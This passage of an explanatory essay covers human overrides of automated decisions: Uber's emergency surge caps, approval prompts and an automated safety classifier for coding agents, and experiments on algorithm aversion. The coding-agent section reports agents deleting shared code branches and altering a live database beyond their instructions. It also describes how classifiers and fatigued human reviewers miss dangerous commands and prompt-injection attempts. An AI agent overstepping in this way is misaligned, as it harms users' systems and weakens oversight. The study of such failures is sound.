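m₁ ≥ m₂ ≥ m₃ ≥ m₄ ≥ … ≥ m₆₀

The cap is m₄, the fourth-highest daily peak. If the five most expensive days reached 4.5, 4.0, 3.4, 2.8 and 2.6 times the normal fare, the cap is 2.8, and a ride that normally costs $20 can cost no more than $56. Sixty days contain at least eight Saturdays, so the cap is probably close to the price on a busy Saturday night, which still allows some surge pricing.

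The company extended the policy to other American cities, but not to Sydney. Uber also promised, in *Partnership with American Red Cross to Support Cities and Citizens During Disasters*, to donate its 20 per cent commission on surge trips during disasters. The donation removes most of Uber's direct profit from an emergency surge, while drivers still earn more.

The Sydney reversal depended on somebody noticing the problem, changing the price and arranging refunds. The New York rule sets the response in advance. Once the governor declares an emergency, the cap is calculated from past prices, and nobody at Uber has to decide whether a storm is bad enough. The cap is then part of the system, which applies it autonomously, rather than an override.

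Under the rule, Uber capped fares during a January 2015 blizzard at 2.8 times the normal price in New York and 2.9 times in Boston, according to Geier (2015). A year later, it capped them at 3.5 times the normal price in New York City from 8 a.m. on a Saturday until the mayor declared the snow emergency over, according to Digital Trends' *Uber reaches deal with NY attorney general to cap surge pricing*.

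But the New York rule only moves the judgment from Uber to the governor, because the law counts a disruption as abnormal only if it leads to a declared state of emergency. Forecasters can predict a snowstorm days ahead, but a gunman gives no warning, so even a worldwide version of the rule might not have changed fares in Sydney that morning.

### Attacks and rail failures since 2014

Uber has therefore continued to rely on people in sudden emergencies, and they have often acted after fares had gone up. During the London Bridge attack in June 2017, Uber suspended surge pricing nearly an hour after the attack began and later refunded riders in the affected areas, according to Fortune (2017). Local offices made these decisions until September 2018, when Uber gave the job to a 24-hour security centre. Engadget's *Uber pledges to cap trip pricing during major emergencies* (2018) reported that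 the centre "will cap" prices in an emergency.

Fares still rose in April 2022, after a shooting at a Brooklyn subway station. Davalos (2022), in *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting*, reports that Uber then switched off surge pricing in the neighbourhood, capped prices across the city and promised refunds. In March 2023 Sydney's whole rail network stopped during the commute home, and some rides that usually cost A$40 rose to A$500. Uber apologised and again offered refunds, according to 1News' *Uber surge prices to be capped in NSW* (2023).

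The state government responded by improving the flow of information. Under the deal described in the NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement*, Uber's security staff have a direct contact in the state's Transport Management Centre and limit surge pricing until other transport is available. The Daily Aus' *Uber will limit surge pricing in NSW* reports that the limit is double the normal fare, which still gives drivers some extra reward for coming.

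Uber's current policy still leaves much to judgment. Staff at four regional security centres decide whether an event looks like a major emergency. If it does, they "may immediately cap" fares nearby, according to Uber's *Looking Out for the Uber Community During an Emergency*, where the 2018 wording was "will". Local laws on emergency prices also apply. Caps have become harder to define, because a limit of double the normal fare now depends on whose normal fare the company uses. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* (2026) found that Uber and Lyft quote different customers very different prices for the same ride.

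Delay matters because a refund helps only people who took the ride, not someone who saw a price of A$500 and started walking. In Brooklyn, the city had sent emergency alerts before fares spiked, so Uber could have let such an alert trigger a temporary cap and asked its staff to confirm or lift it within minutes. Suppose a needless cap does 1 unit of harm through longer waits, the lack of a cap in a real emergency does 50, and the check takes almost no effort. By the override formula, the cap is worth imposing if the chance that the alert is genuine exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that a cap does more good than harm in a real emergency.

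### The case for leaving the price alone

Critics of caps dispute that assumption. The Manhattan Institute's *Limiting Uber's Surge During Juno Makes Bad Situation Worse* argued before the 2015 blizzard that the New York cap would hurt people when they most needed a ride. A lower price gives drivers less reason to leave home, and people with no urgent need take some of the cars.

Drivers do respond to surge prices. Lu, Frazier and Kislev (2018), in a study that Uber publishes on its website, found that access to the surge-price map explained 10 to 60 per cent of drivers' decisions about where to position themselves. Castillo's Houston data also show drivers moving towards high prices. It is less clear whether surge pricing increases the overall supply of drivers. A study in Guangzhou and Shenzhen found that it motivated part-time drivers to work more but discouraged full-time ones, according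 to South China Morning Post's *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?*. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) identifies places where surges may be caused by odd patterns in the supply of drivers rather than by rider demand.

The argument about demand looks weaker. In a 2020 draft, Castillo finds that riders respond very little to price in the short run, so a surge may not lead many of them to wait. A fare four times the usual price could have a larger effect.

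These studies concern ordinary driving, so they do not measure how many drivers will approach a siege for a higher fare or stay away because of a cap. A driver who would cross town for double pay after a concert might refuse to go near a gunman at any price. Uber did warn riders in Virginia that they might wait longer during a 2015 snowstorm, when a cap was in force, but snow and high demand lengthen waits even without a cap.

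A company can also limit what riders pay without cutting what drivers earn. Uber paid for the free rides in Sydney. During the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, it offered evacuees free rides worth up to $40 and said drivers' earnings would not change, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Uber, Lyft offering free rides to evacuees impacted by Los Angeles wildfires* (2025).

Business Insider's *Here's Why Uber Shouldn't Change Its Surge Pricing* objects that this still leaves too few cars, because many more riders will ask for a trip at $80 than at $200. That is true, and the company needs another way to decide who gets a car. In Los Angeles the free rides had to start or end at designated locations, which favoured people who were leaving the fires. The subsidy is also expensive, since in Business Insider's example the driver receives $160 and Uber has to add $80 of its own. Uber can probably afford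 that for one district on one day, and on the present evidence the subsidy is a better response to a siege than either an uncapped surge or a cap that also reduces drivers' pay.

### Recognising such decisions in advance

*Designing Decision Rights for AI*, published in 2026 by the Center for Information Systems Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT CISR), offers a way to sort decisions before trouble starts. It draws on thirty interviews with executives at nine companies. Its AI Decision Matrix rates decisions by ambiguity, which is how unclear the answer is from the data, and by risk, which is how much harm a wrong decision does, including how hard it is to reverse. The examples below come from One NZ, a New Zealand telecommunications company.

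| Type of decision | Ambiguity | Risk | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Low | Low | AI acts, and a person watches for patterns | Choosing customers for a marketing campaign |
| Consequential | Low | High | AI acts within set limits, and people handle exceptions | Upgrading a customer's plan |
| Exploratory | High | Low | AI proposes, and people choose and revise | Ideas for advertisements |
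| Strategic | High | High | People decide with AI's support | Balancing demand and capacity in the network |

An ordinary surge fare is a routine decision, because supply and demand determine the price and a refund can correct a mistake. During the siege, no one could tell from the data whether attracting drivers mattered more than keeping rides affordable, and a wrong choice could put people in danger. The decision had become strategic within a morning, although the algorithm was the same. The matrix helps a firm decide how to treat each type of decision, but it includes no way to detect when a decision changes type.

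One NZ's safeguards would not have provided one either. Its leaders insist that the company must never get a price wrong for a customer. That rule would catch a billing error, but the Sydney fares were correct by Uber's formula. One NZ also tries new agents on small groups of customers first, but an emergency like the siege is unlikely to happen during a trial.

A firm can start looking for warning signs in its own systems by writing down, for each automated decision, what the system maximises and which events would make that the wrong aim. Every objective omits most goals, but this matters only when an event makes an omitted goal relevant, as the gunman did with safety.

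Uber can also ask whether the harm is reversible. It can refund a fare, but it cannot undo an hour spent near a gunman. Another reason for a person to step in is harm to people who have never used the app, who may suffer if a crowd cannot leave a street that the police need to clear. Some decisions also set a precedent. When Uber suspended surge pricing after the London Bridge attack, its London manager pointed out that the company had done the same after the attacks in Manchester and Westminster. By then a refusal would have been hard to defend. The algorithm can keep setting prices after a concert, where its model still omits some goals but none of these other concerns applies.

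The same signs can excuse almost any override if nobody has defined them beforehand. A manager who wants to cut fares because a competitor did can call the decision strategic, and nobody can disprove that with the model's data, because the model doesn't measure the supposed stakes. High stakes also don't make the manager's judgment more accurate, as the radiologists' error rates showed.

The firm should therefore decide in advance which events justify an override, who may order it, what that person may change and when the change ends. The New York agreement settled these points for declared emergencies, much as some software firms list the actions a coding agent may never take unless asked. Uber's current policy, however, does not define a "major emergency" or specify when the company must cap prices.

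No list will cover every event, so somebody still needs the power to act without a rule. That person should record the reason at the time, and the firm should decide soon afterward whether to do the same in similar cases. Curran's apology in December 2014 promised a standard global policy, but Uber's local offices kept deciding case by case until September 2018.

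## Coding agents that ask permission for every action

Uber's staff step in during occasional emergencies, but developers who work with coding agents have had to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, nearly all of them harmless. A coding agent is a language model that can use tools on a developer's computer. The developer describes a task, such as fixing the discount on a shop's checkout page. The model proposes an action, such as searching the shop's files for the word "discount", and the surrounding program carries it out and returns the result. The model then keeps proposing actions in this way until it reports that it has finished.

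Many of these actions are shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. They can run a test, but they can also delete a database or send a password to a stranger's server. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, point out that such effects may never appear in the finished code, so a developer who checks only the code will miss them. They can also be accidental. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents at the company, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In one, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. In another, an agent tried to alter the structure of a live database.

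Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the program, by Anthropic's count. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had at some point switched the prompts off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

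*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the permission prompt contained too little information for a sensible decision; some reports involved both. Having to approve every action had led many users to give blanket approval.

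### One dangerous command among ordinary prompts

Anthropic measured how well the remaining users read their prompts by planting a fault, the method that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends for checking reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

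Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused the command. An automated check Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, a decline expected from approval fatigue. The check's block rate did not change with session length.

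Using both the testers and the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, and a person would have had to read every prompt. The check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused six of them, or about 5 per cent. The check blocked 800 commands that the testers approved.

The testers had less reason to be careful than developers at work, because their own code was not at risk and they could reasonably assume that a command in a test environment would do no damage. Each tester also met only one dangerous command, so the study cannot show whether people become more careful after a scare. The late-session figure may partly reflect which testers got that far, since those who clicked quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. For these reasons, 13.6 per cent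 is a poor estimate of the share of dangerous commands that developers catch in their own projects, but even at three times that rate, people would catch far fewer than the check.

People did much better in a smaller experiment by an independent researcher. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these. They had only 18 prompts to read, each in ordinary language that named the recipient or the amount of money, and the whole session took about 11 minutes.

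In a second group, a model screened the actions first and referred ten of them to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants blocked 53.9 per cent of those seven, so they approved nearly half of the actions the model had correctly flagged. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since most people in both groups let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight and may have welcomed the call. But the result shows that a good automated check adds little protection if it only refers actions to a person who then approves them.

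### Why people refuse plans but approve commands

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. This alone doesn't show that they are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9 per cent. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code sometimes presents before it starts work, and that contrast is stronger evidence of carelessness than the approval rate by itself.

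One likely reason is that developers know things about a plan that the agent does not. For example, the agent may plan to rewrite the whole checkout page when the developer knows that another team will replace it next month. This kind of missing context makes overrides valuable. But when the agent asks to run a particular command, the developer usually has to judge what the command will do to the computer, and may know less about that than the model does.

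In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent because it had changed more than they asked. Only 34 per cent mentioned a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings are probably more common than dangerous commands, so the survey can't show which kind of error people are better at spotting.

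Plans are also easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that plans and diffs (side-by-side displays of what a change adds and removes) give the reviewer the most information. Most approval prompts in actual products show a one-line raw command, which gives the least information. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to let through several risky types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems.

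The 39 per cent figure shows that people are paying attention when they review plans, but it should be interpreted cautiously. Rejecting a plan takes little effort and may only mean "try a different version", and nobody has checked whether the rejected plans were worse than the accepted ones.

Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer spends five seconds on each prompt (both figures are invented). If the reviewer catches 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, as the testers did, they read about 7,350 prompts for each one caught, which takes roughly ten hours. Users object to something in about two of every five plans. Even if most of those objections are matters of taste, an hour spent reviewing plans looks far more productive than an hour spent reviewing individual commands.

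### Approvals that say little about safety

Developers often know that they skim permission requests. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of those who answered the questions about permissions, 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 21 per cent approved by default and 34 per cent had become less careful over time. About three-quarters said they looked more closely when an agent wanted to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

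Developers who review an agent's code carefully do not seem much more careful about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 61 per cent of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not, by 70 per cent to 43 per cent. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Warning staff about the dangers will probably do little to fix the problem.

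These habits make approval logs poor evidence for deciding whether an agent can run without supervision. Late in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about 95 per cent of plainly dangerous commands, so even a 97 per cent approval rate from tired staff would not show that an agent's commands are safe. Salerno and colleagues accordingly warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference. Managers would get better evidence by planting test commands or by checking afterwards what a command did.

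### The automated check

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, run without a check. Edits inside the project's folder also run without a check, because the developer can review and undo them with version control. A classifier, which is a separate language model, judges all other actions. It compares each one with the user's request and with a list of risky kinds of action, such as permanently destroying data or interfering with shared systems.

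If the classifier approves an action, it runs immediately. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person. This escalation rule responds to repeated blocks, not to low confidence in a single case.

The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves, and organisations can add their own prohibitions. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes major changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on, because the stakes are unusually high, as with ride prices in an emergency.

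In effect, Anthropic has sorted actions into three categories: those the agent takes without a check, those it takes if they pass a check, and those left to the person. Developers had not sorted actions very consistently themselves. When Wu and colleagues asked how much independence people gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, differences between developers accounted for 28 per cent of the variation and differences between kinds of work for only 2 per cent. Much of the rest may reflect individual developers treating kinds of work differently, but developers agreed little on which work deserved closer supervision. Wu and colleagues recommend that teams agree on permissions instead of leaving them to personal habit.

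The check sometimes blocks acceptable actions and sometimes misses ones it should stop, and Anthropic had to decide which mistake it preferred. In an earlier test that Anthropic described, a fast first stage wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. A slower second stage reviewed the actions the first had flagged and cut the wrongful blocks to 0.4 per cent. But it also released some actions that the first stage had rightly stopped, which raised the share the system missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent on a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

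In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Users know better than any model what they have agreed to, so although the change is an improvement for people who don't approve every action carefully, Anthropic conceded that it is "arguably a regression" for those who do.

Companies that use auto mode seem to keep people involved when the agent's actions affect live systems or other people. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed staff at three Anthropic customers. A cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto returns to manual checks when a session touches live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology firm, has set the system not to approve emails and chat messages to other people. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all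 his coding but personally reads the agent's comments on colleagues' work. Anthropic chose and published these accounts, so they illustrate good practice but don't show how common it is.

### Harm in real sessions

Planting a command can test what a reviewer would miss, but not how much damage follows in ordinary work. To study that damage, Anthropic looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as severe if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

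Severe harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 per cent of flagged sessions in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

These percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk in a typical session. If the safety systems flagged 10 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 10,000 auto-mode sessions, the rates of severe harm would be 0.63 and 0.72 per 10,000, and auto mode would be slightly worse. If they flagged both kinds equally often, auto mode would be much better. Anthropic's article does not give the flagging rates.

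Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a live database may have kept manual approval because the work was dangerous, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto-mode sessions probably contain more actions, because the agent works longer without a pause, and this would make auto mode look worse. The comparison is useful mainly because its result agrees in direction with the tester study's and comes from real work. A trial that assigned the two modes at random and counted harm across all sessions would give much better evidence.

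### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, six months before the new default, found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between one instruction and the next stop), compared with 5 per cent for newcomers with about ten sessions.

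Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each step before it happens, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see it going wrong. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it. The company concludes that a law requiring human approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

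The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't show that experienced users catch more mistakes. A person who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, which is not counted as an interruption in these data. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, where more goes wrong. Even experienced users leave more than 90 per cent of turns uninterrupted, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and nobody has counted how many of those turns should have been stopped.

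Interrupting a coding agent works well only if the damage takes time or can be undone. A developer can stop an agent that is rewriting the wrong page and restore the old version, but an interruption is useless by the time anyone notices that the agent has deleted a live database. Combining monitoring for ordinary work with a hard block on irreversible actions therefore makes more sense than using either alone.

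### How supervision wears down the supervisor

Mitchell and colleagues think a deeper problem than the number of prompts is that someone who uses an agent has to do a job and supervise the agent at the same time. They say the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so the person takes shortcuts, such as trusting an explanation because it is fluent. Combined with the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge described in 1983, they write, this means that "oversight degrades the overseer".

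Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not claim to have observed all of it. Developers of AI systems often treat users' approval as a sign that an agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If tired users approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will favour agents that produce such output. That output makes careful review even harder, so the next round of approvals is a less reliable sign of good work. The first step, in which tired users approve too readily, is well supported by the testers who approved almost anything after 50 prompts.

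The same study provides no evidence of lasting loss of skill. A tester who is tired at the fiftieth prompt may be alert again the next morning, but a developer who has not written a database command for two years cannot recover the knowledge by taking a break. Auto mode relieves the fatigue but could make the loss of skill worse. When the agent is blocked three times in a row, control returns to a developer who has gone a long time without checking its actions and now has to handle a difficult case.

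Mitchell and colleagues suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a meaningful unit of work and then presents all its changes as one diff. This fits the evidence that people judge diffs and plans better than single commands. They also suggest that employers give reviewers who miss planted errors a break or a different task, and make sure that whoever approves the output does not benefit from approving it. However, testing reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and early evidence suggests that people dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

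Some people expect users to adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. The February data partly support the expectation that users will adapt, since experienced users did change how they supervised. But they may have been adapting more to the tedium of the prompts than to the risk, and only a measure of missed errors could distinguish the two.

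### Limiting what an agent can reach

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, agrees that confirmation fatigue is real and that an automated check is better than constant requests for approval. But he notes that the check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He worries less about accidents than about outsiders who hide hostile instructions in material the agent reads. Anthropic reports that in tests it commissioned from an outside firm, none of 720 such attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. Willison would like more independent confirmation before he believes the problem is solved.

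Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. An agent that has no password for the live database cannot delete it, even if nobody is watching. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82 per cent of developers said they were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, 34 per cent of the answers they coded mentioned firm limits and 19 per cent mentioned being able to undo mistakes.

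Isolation takes work to maintain because someone has to configure every new capability. An agent that must update a live website also needs access to it, and for such tasks an organisation still has to rely on an automated check, a person or both. Willison's approach reduces the number of actions that need these safeguards.

The choice now affects people who don't write software. In late October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. The tests it had published in August covered only Claude Code. Coding mistakes are unusually easy to catch and undo, because developers can run tests and restore old versions, but an assistant that sends a private document to the wrong client cannot take it back. Yan's experiment is closer to this wider use. A third group of participants set rules in advance for spending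 money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of these rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

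## Experiments on whether control over a forecast builds trust

Psychologists have used simpler tasks to study the wish for control that Yan's participants showed. In these tasks, people decide whether to rely on a statistical forecast. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can change its answer, even slightly. It is less clear whether this willingness amounts to trust, and the changes often make the forecasts worse.

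### Abandoning the better forecaster

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people in a university laboratory to act as business school admissions officers. They saw eight facts about each past applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well that person had later done compared with classmates. A statistical model predicted the same thing from the same facts. Some participants first saw how accurate 15 practice forecasts by the model, themselves or both had been, while others saw no practice forecasts. Everyone then chose whether their pay for forecasting ten more applicants would depend on the model's forecasts or their own.

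People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it beat them. The model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. The result was similar when people chose between the model and another participant. It also held in a task about airline passengers, where people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's.

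The reason seems to be that people judge a model's mistakes more harshly than a person's. In all four studies that tested this, seeing the model's errors lowered participants' confidence in it, but seeing a person's larger errors lowered confidence in that person in only one study. People also expected too much of the model. In one airline study, participants with no experience of the task expected it to rank about 30 of the 50 American states exactly right, but it ranked only six correctly.

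Participants thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes and, in the admissions task, at detecting exceptions. Meehl warned about the second belief, which had little basis here because participants had no information about the applicants that was not also in the model. The first belief may be easier to change. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume algorithms cannot learn from mistakes, and that pointing out an algorithm's ability to learn reduces the aversion.

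Most of Dietvorst's participants chose the model if they had not seen it perform, which is evidence against reading "algorithm aversion" as a general dislike of machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found in six experiments that lay people follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm. *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, a conference paper, reports that most experiments in which people receive advice and may revise their own estimate find either this preference or no difference. People in such experiments always keep the final say, which may be why aversion rarely appears. Aversion also disappears as the error shown to participants gets smaller, according to *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*.

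### A forecast that people can adjust

In a second set of experiments, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts. Participants used nine facts about each of 20 real high school students to predict how the student had ranked, from 0 to 100, on a national maths test. They earned more for accurate forecasts. They learned that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 points on average, and before starting they had to commit either to the model or to their own judgment.

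| Experiment | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share choosing the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 288 people | None | 32% |
| | Up to 10 points on each forecast | 76% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Online, 816 people | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 points on each forecast | 71% |
| | Up to 5 points on each forecast | 71% |
| | Up to 2 points on each forecast | 68% |

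(The laboratory experiment had a fourth group, who saw every forecast and could change it freely, so they had no such choice to make.)

The groups that could adjust the model's forecasts were also more accurate than the groups that could not, because more of their members used the model. The adjustments did not have to improve the forecasts for this to happen.

The size of the permitted change made almost no difference to people's choices. A change of two points can barely reduce an average error of 17.5, and people who had that option changed forecasts by only 1.3 points on average. They seem to have wanted some say in the result more than the ability to correct it. The wish also extends to forecasts made by people. In another experiment, the option to adjust forecasts by up to five points raised the share of people who would rely on another person's forecasts from 21 to 41 per cent, and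 the share who would rely on an algorithm's from 46 to 69 per cent.

A third experiment, with 818 people, tested how people respond after using the model and learning how far off their forecasts were. In the first round, the researchers randomly assigned participants to use the model's forecasts unchanged, adjust them by up to 10 points or adjust them freely. Free adjustment made the forecasts significantly less accurate than the model alone, while adjustment within 10 points had no detectable effect on accuracy. People who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied than those who could not, and the limit made no difference to their satisfaction.

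Participants then chose a method for a second round. Among those who had been able to adjust the model, 30 per cent chose to use it unchanged, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. Dietvorst and colleagues think that adjusting the forecasts may have raised people's opinion of the model relative to themselves. They acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that the group that could not adjust the model had made no forecasts, so it had received no feedback on how bad its own would be.

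### What later experiments found

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a different task, asking 280 participants to predict hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time. About 51 per cent chose the model when they could not change its predictions, and 74 per cent when they could shift them by up to 50 bikes. The average error was 128 bikes in the group that could not change the predictions, 110 in the group that could make limited changes and 100 in a group that could change them freely. Using the model's predictions unchanged would have given an average error of about 80, lower than any group's.

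Half of the participants also saw charts of how each factor affected the model's predictions. Of these, 64 per cent chose the model, compared with 60 per cent of those who didn't see the charts, a difference that could easily be chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculated that they would have needed about 1,300 people to reliably detect such a small effect on accuracy. The charts may help a little, but the power to adjust had a much larger effect on people's choices.

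The least encouraging result comes from *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), in which 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, did the maths-test task and chose between forecasts from an algorithm and from another person. The two sources were equally accurate, and participants knew it. People chose the algorithm 66 per cent of the time when they had to accept its forecasts, and about 73 per cent when they could adjust them. Adjustment increased the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 points. Yet people who could adjust the forecasts were more confident in the ones they submitted, at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who could not.

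In this experiment, mentioned earlier, people changed 60 per cent of the forecasts with the largest errors and 64 per cent of the others. The changes they made to these bad forecasts were also smaller. They had only the same facts as the model and received no feedback, so they had little chance of recognising a bad forecast. An expert with other information might do better.

Laboratory sessions last less than an hour, and people's reactions may change with longer use, as they seem to have among the radiologists Goldsmith-Pinkham studied and experienced users of coding agents. But the aversion has not disappeared. Demand planners in McKinley and colleagues' 2026 study reacted more strongly to a poor forecast when it came from a system called AI.

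### Vending machines in Tokyo

Workers in a real business have reasons to reject a machine's advice that laboratory participants do not. Kawaguchi tested an algorithm at a drinks company with vending machines in the Tokyo area. Each week the algorithm chose the products for each machine, recorded their sales and updated its estimates of demand. It increased revenue in simulations, but the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023) reports that it did not do so in the field, because workers on average did not follow it.

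The company rewarded workers for higher sales, so they had a reason to use good advice. According to HKUST (2022), workers said they didn't follow it mainly because of the extra work. The best-performing workers were more likely to ignore the advice. Kawaguchi found that workers who did adopt it used it mostly on machines with volatile sales and avoided using it on the busiest ones. The algorithm therefore had little influence on the machines where a better selection could probably have earned the most.

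Kawaguchi then asked workers to predict the sales of new products and used their predictions as the algorithm's starting values. This made workers somewhat more willing to follow the algorithm's advice. High performers had been the most reluctant to follow it, but they became more likely to do so than other workers. Using workers' predictions had a smaller effect for machines with volatile sales, where workers were already more willing to follow the advice.

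Giving an algorithm a person's forecast at the start has an advantage over letting the person change its answer at the end. The algorithm should give the forecast less weight as sales data accumulate, so the data gradually correct a mistake. Suppose a worker predicts that a new iced tea will sell 30 cans a week, the algorithm gives that prediction as much weight as two weeks of sales, and the tea actually sells 20 cans a week. The estimate is 25 after two weeks and 22 after eight, so the worker has the most influence when data are scarce. If a manager instead adds ten cans to every finished forecast, the same mistake recurs every week.

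### Zara's clearance sales

Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca examined seven clearance campaigns at Zara in which an algorithm recommended price cuts and managers decided whether to make them. In a pilot, managers who followed the recommendations raised clearance revenue by almost 6 per cent, according to IESE Insight's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations*. After Zara introduced the system worldwide, managers followed it less than the company hoped. They sometimes ignored more than half of its recommendations, usually by cutting prices sooner or further. Frequent overrides were associated with lower revenue, though managers with stock that was hard to sell may have been more likely to override the system.

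Part of the problem was that managers and the system pursued different goals. Managers received weekly reports on unsold stock and tried to clear it, while the system tried to maximise revenue over the whole sale. Suppose a shop has 100 coats. If it cuts the price to €30 at once, it sells them all and takes €3,000. If it first sells 50 at €50 and then 40 at €25, it takes €3,500 but has ten coats left. A manager who looks mainly at the stock report will prefer the first plan. (These figures are invented.)

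Most Zara managers also departed from the system more when they had too many recommendations to check. They went back to the old way of pricing because it took the least thought. Developers with approval fatigue from supervising coding agents also do what takes the least thought, but for them that means clicking "approve".

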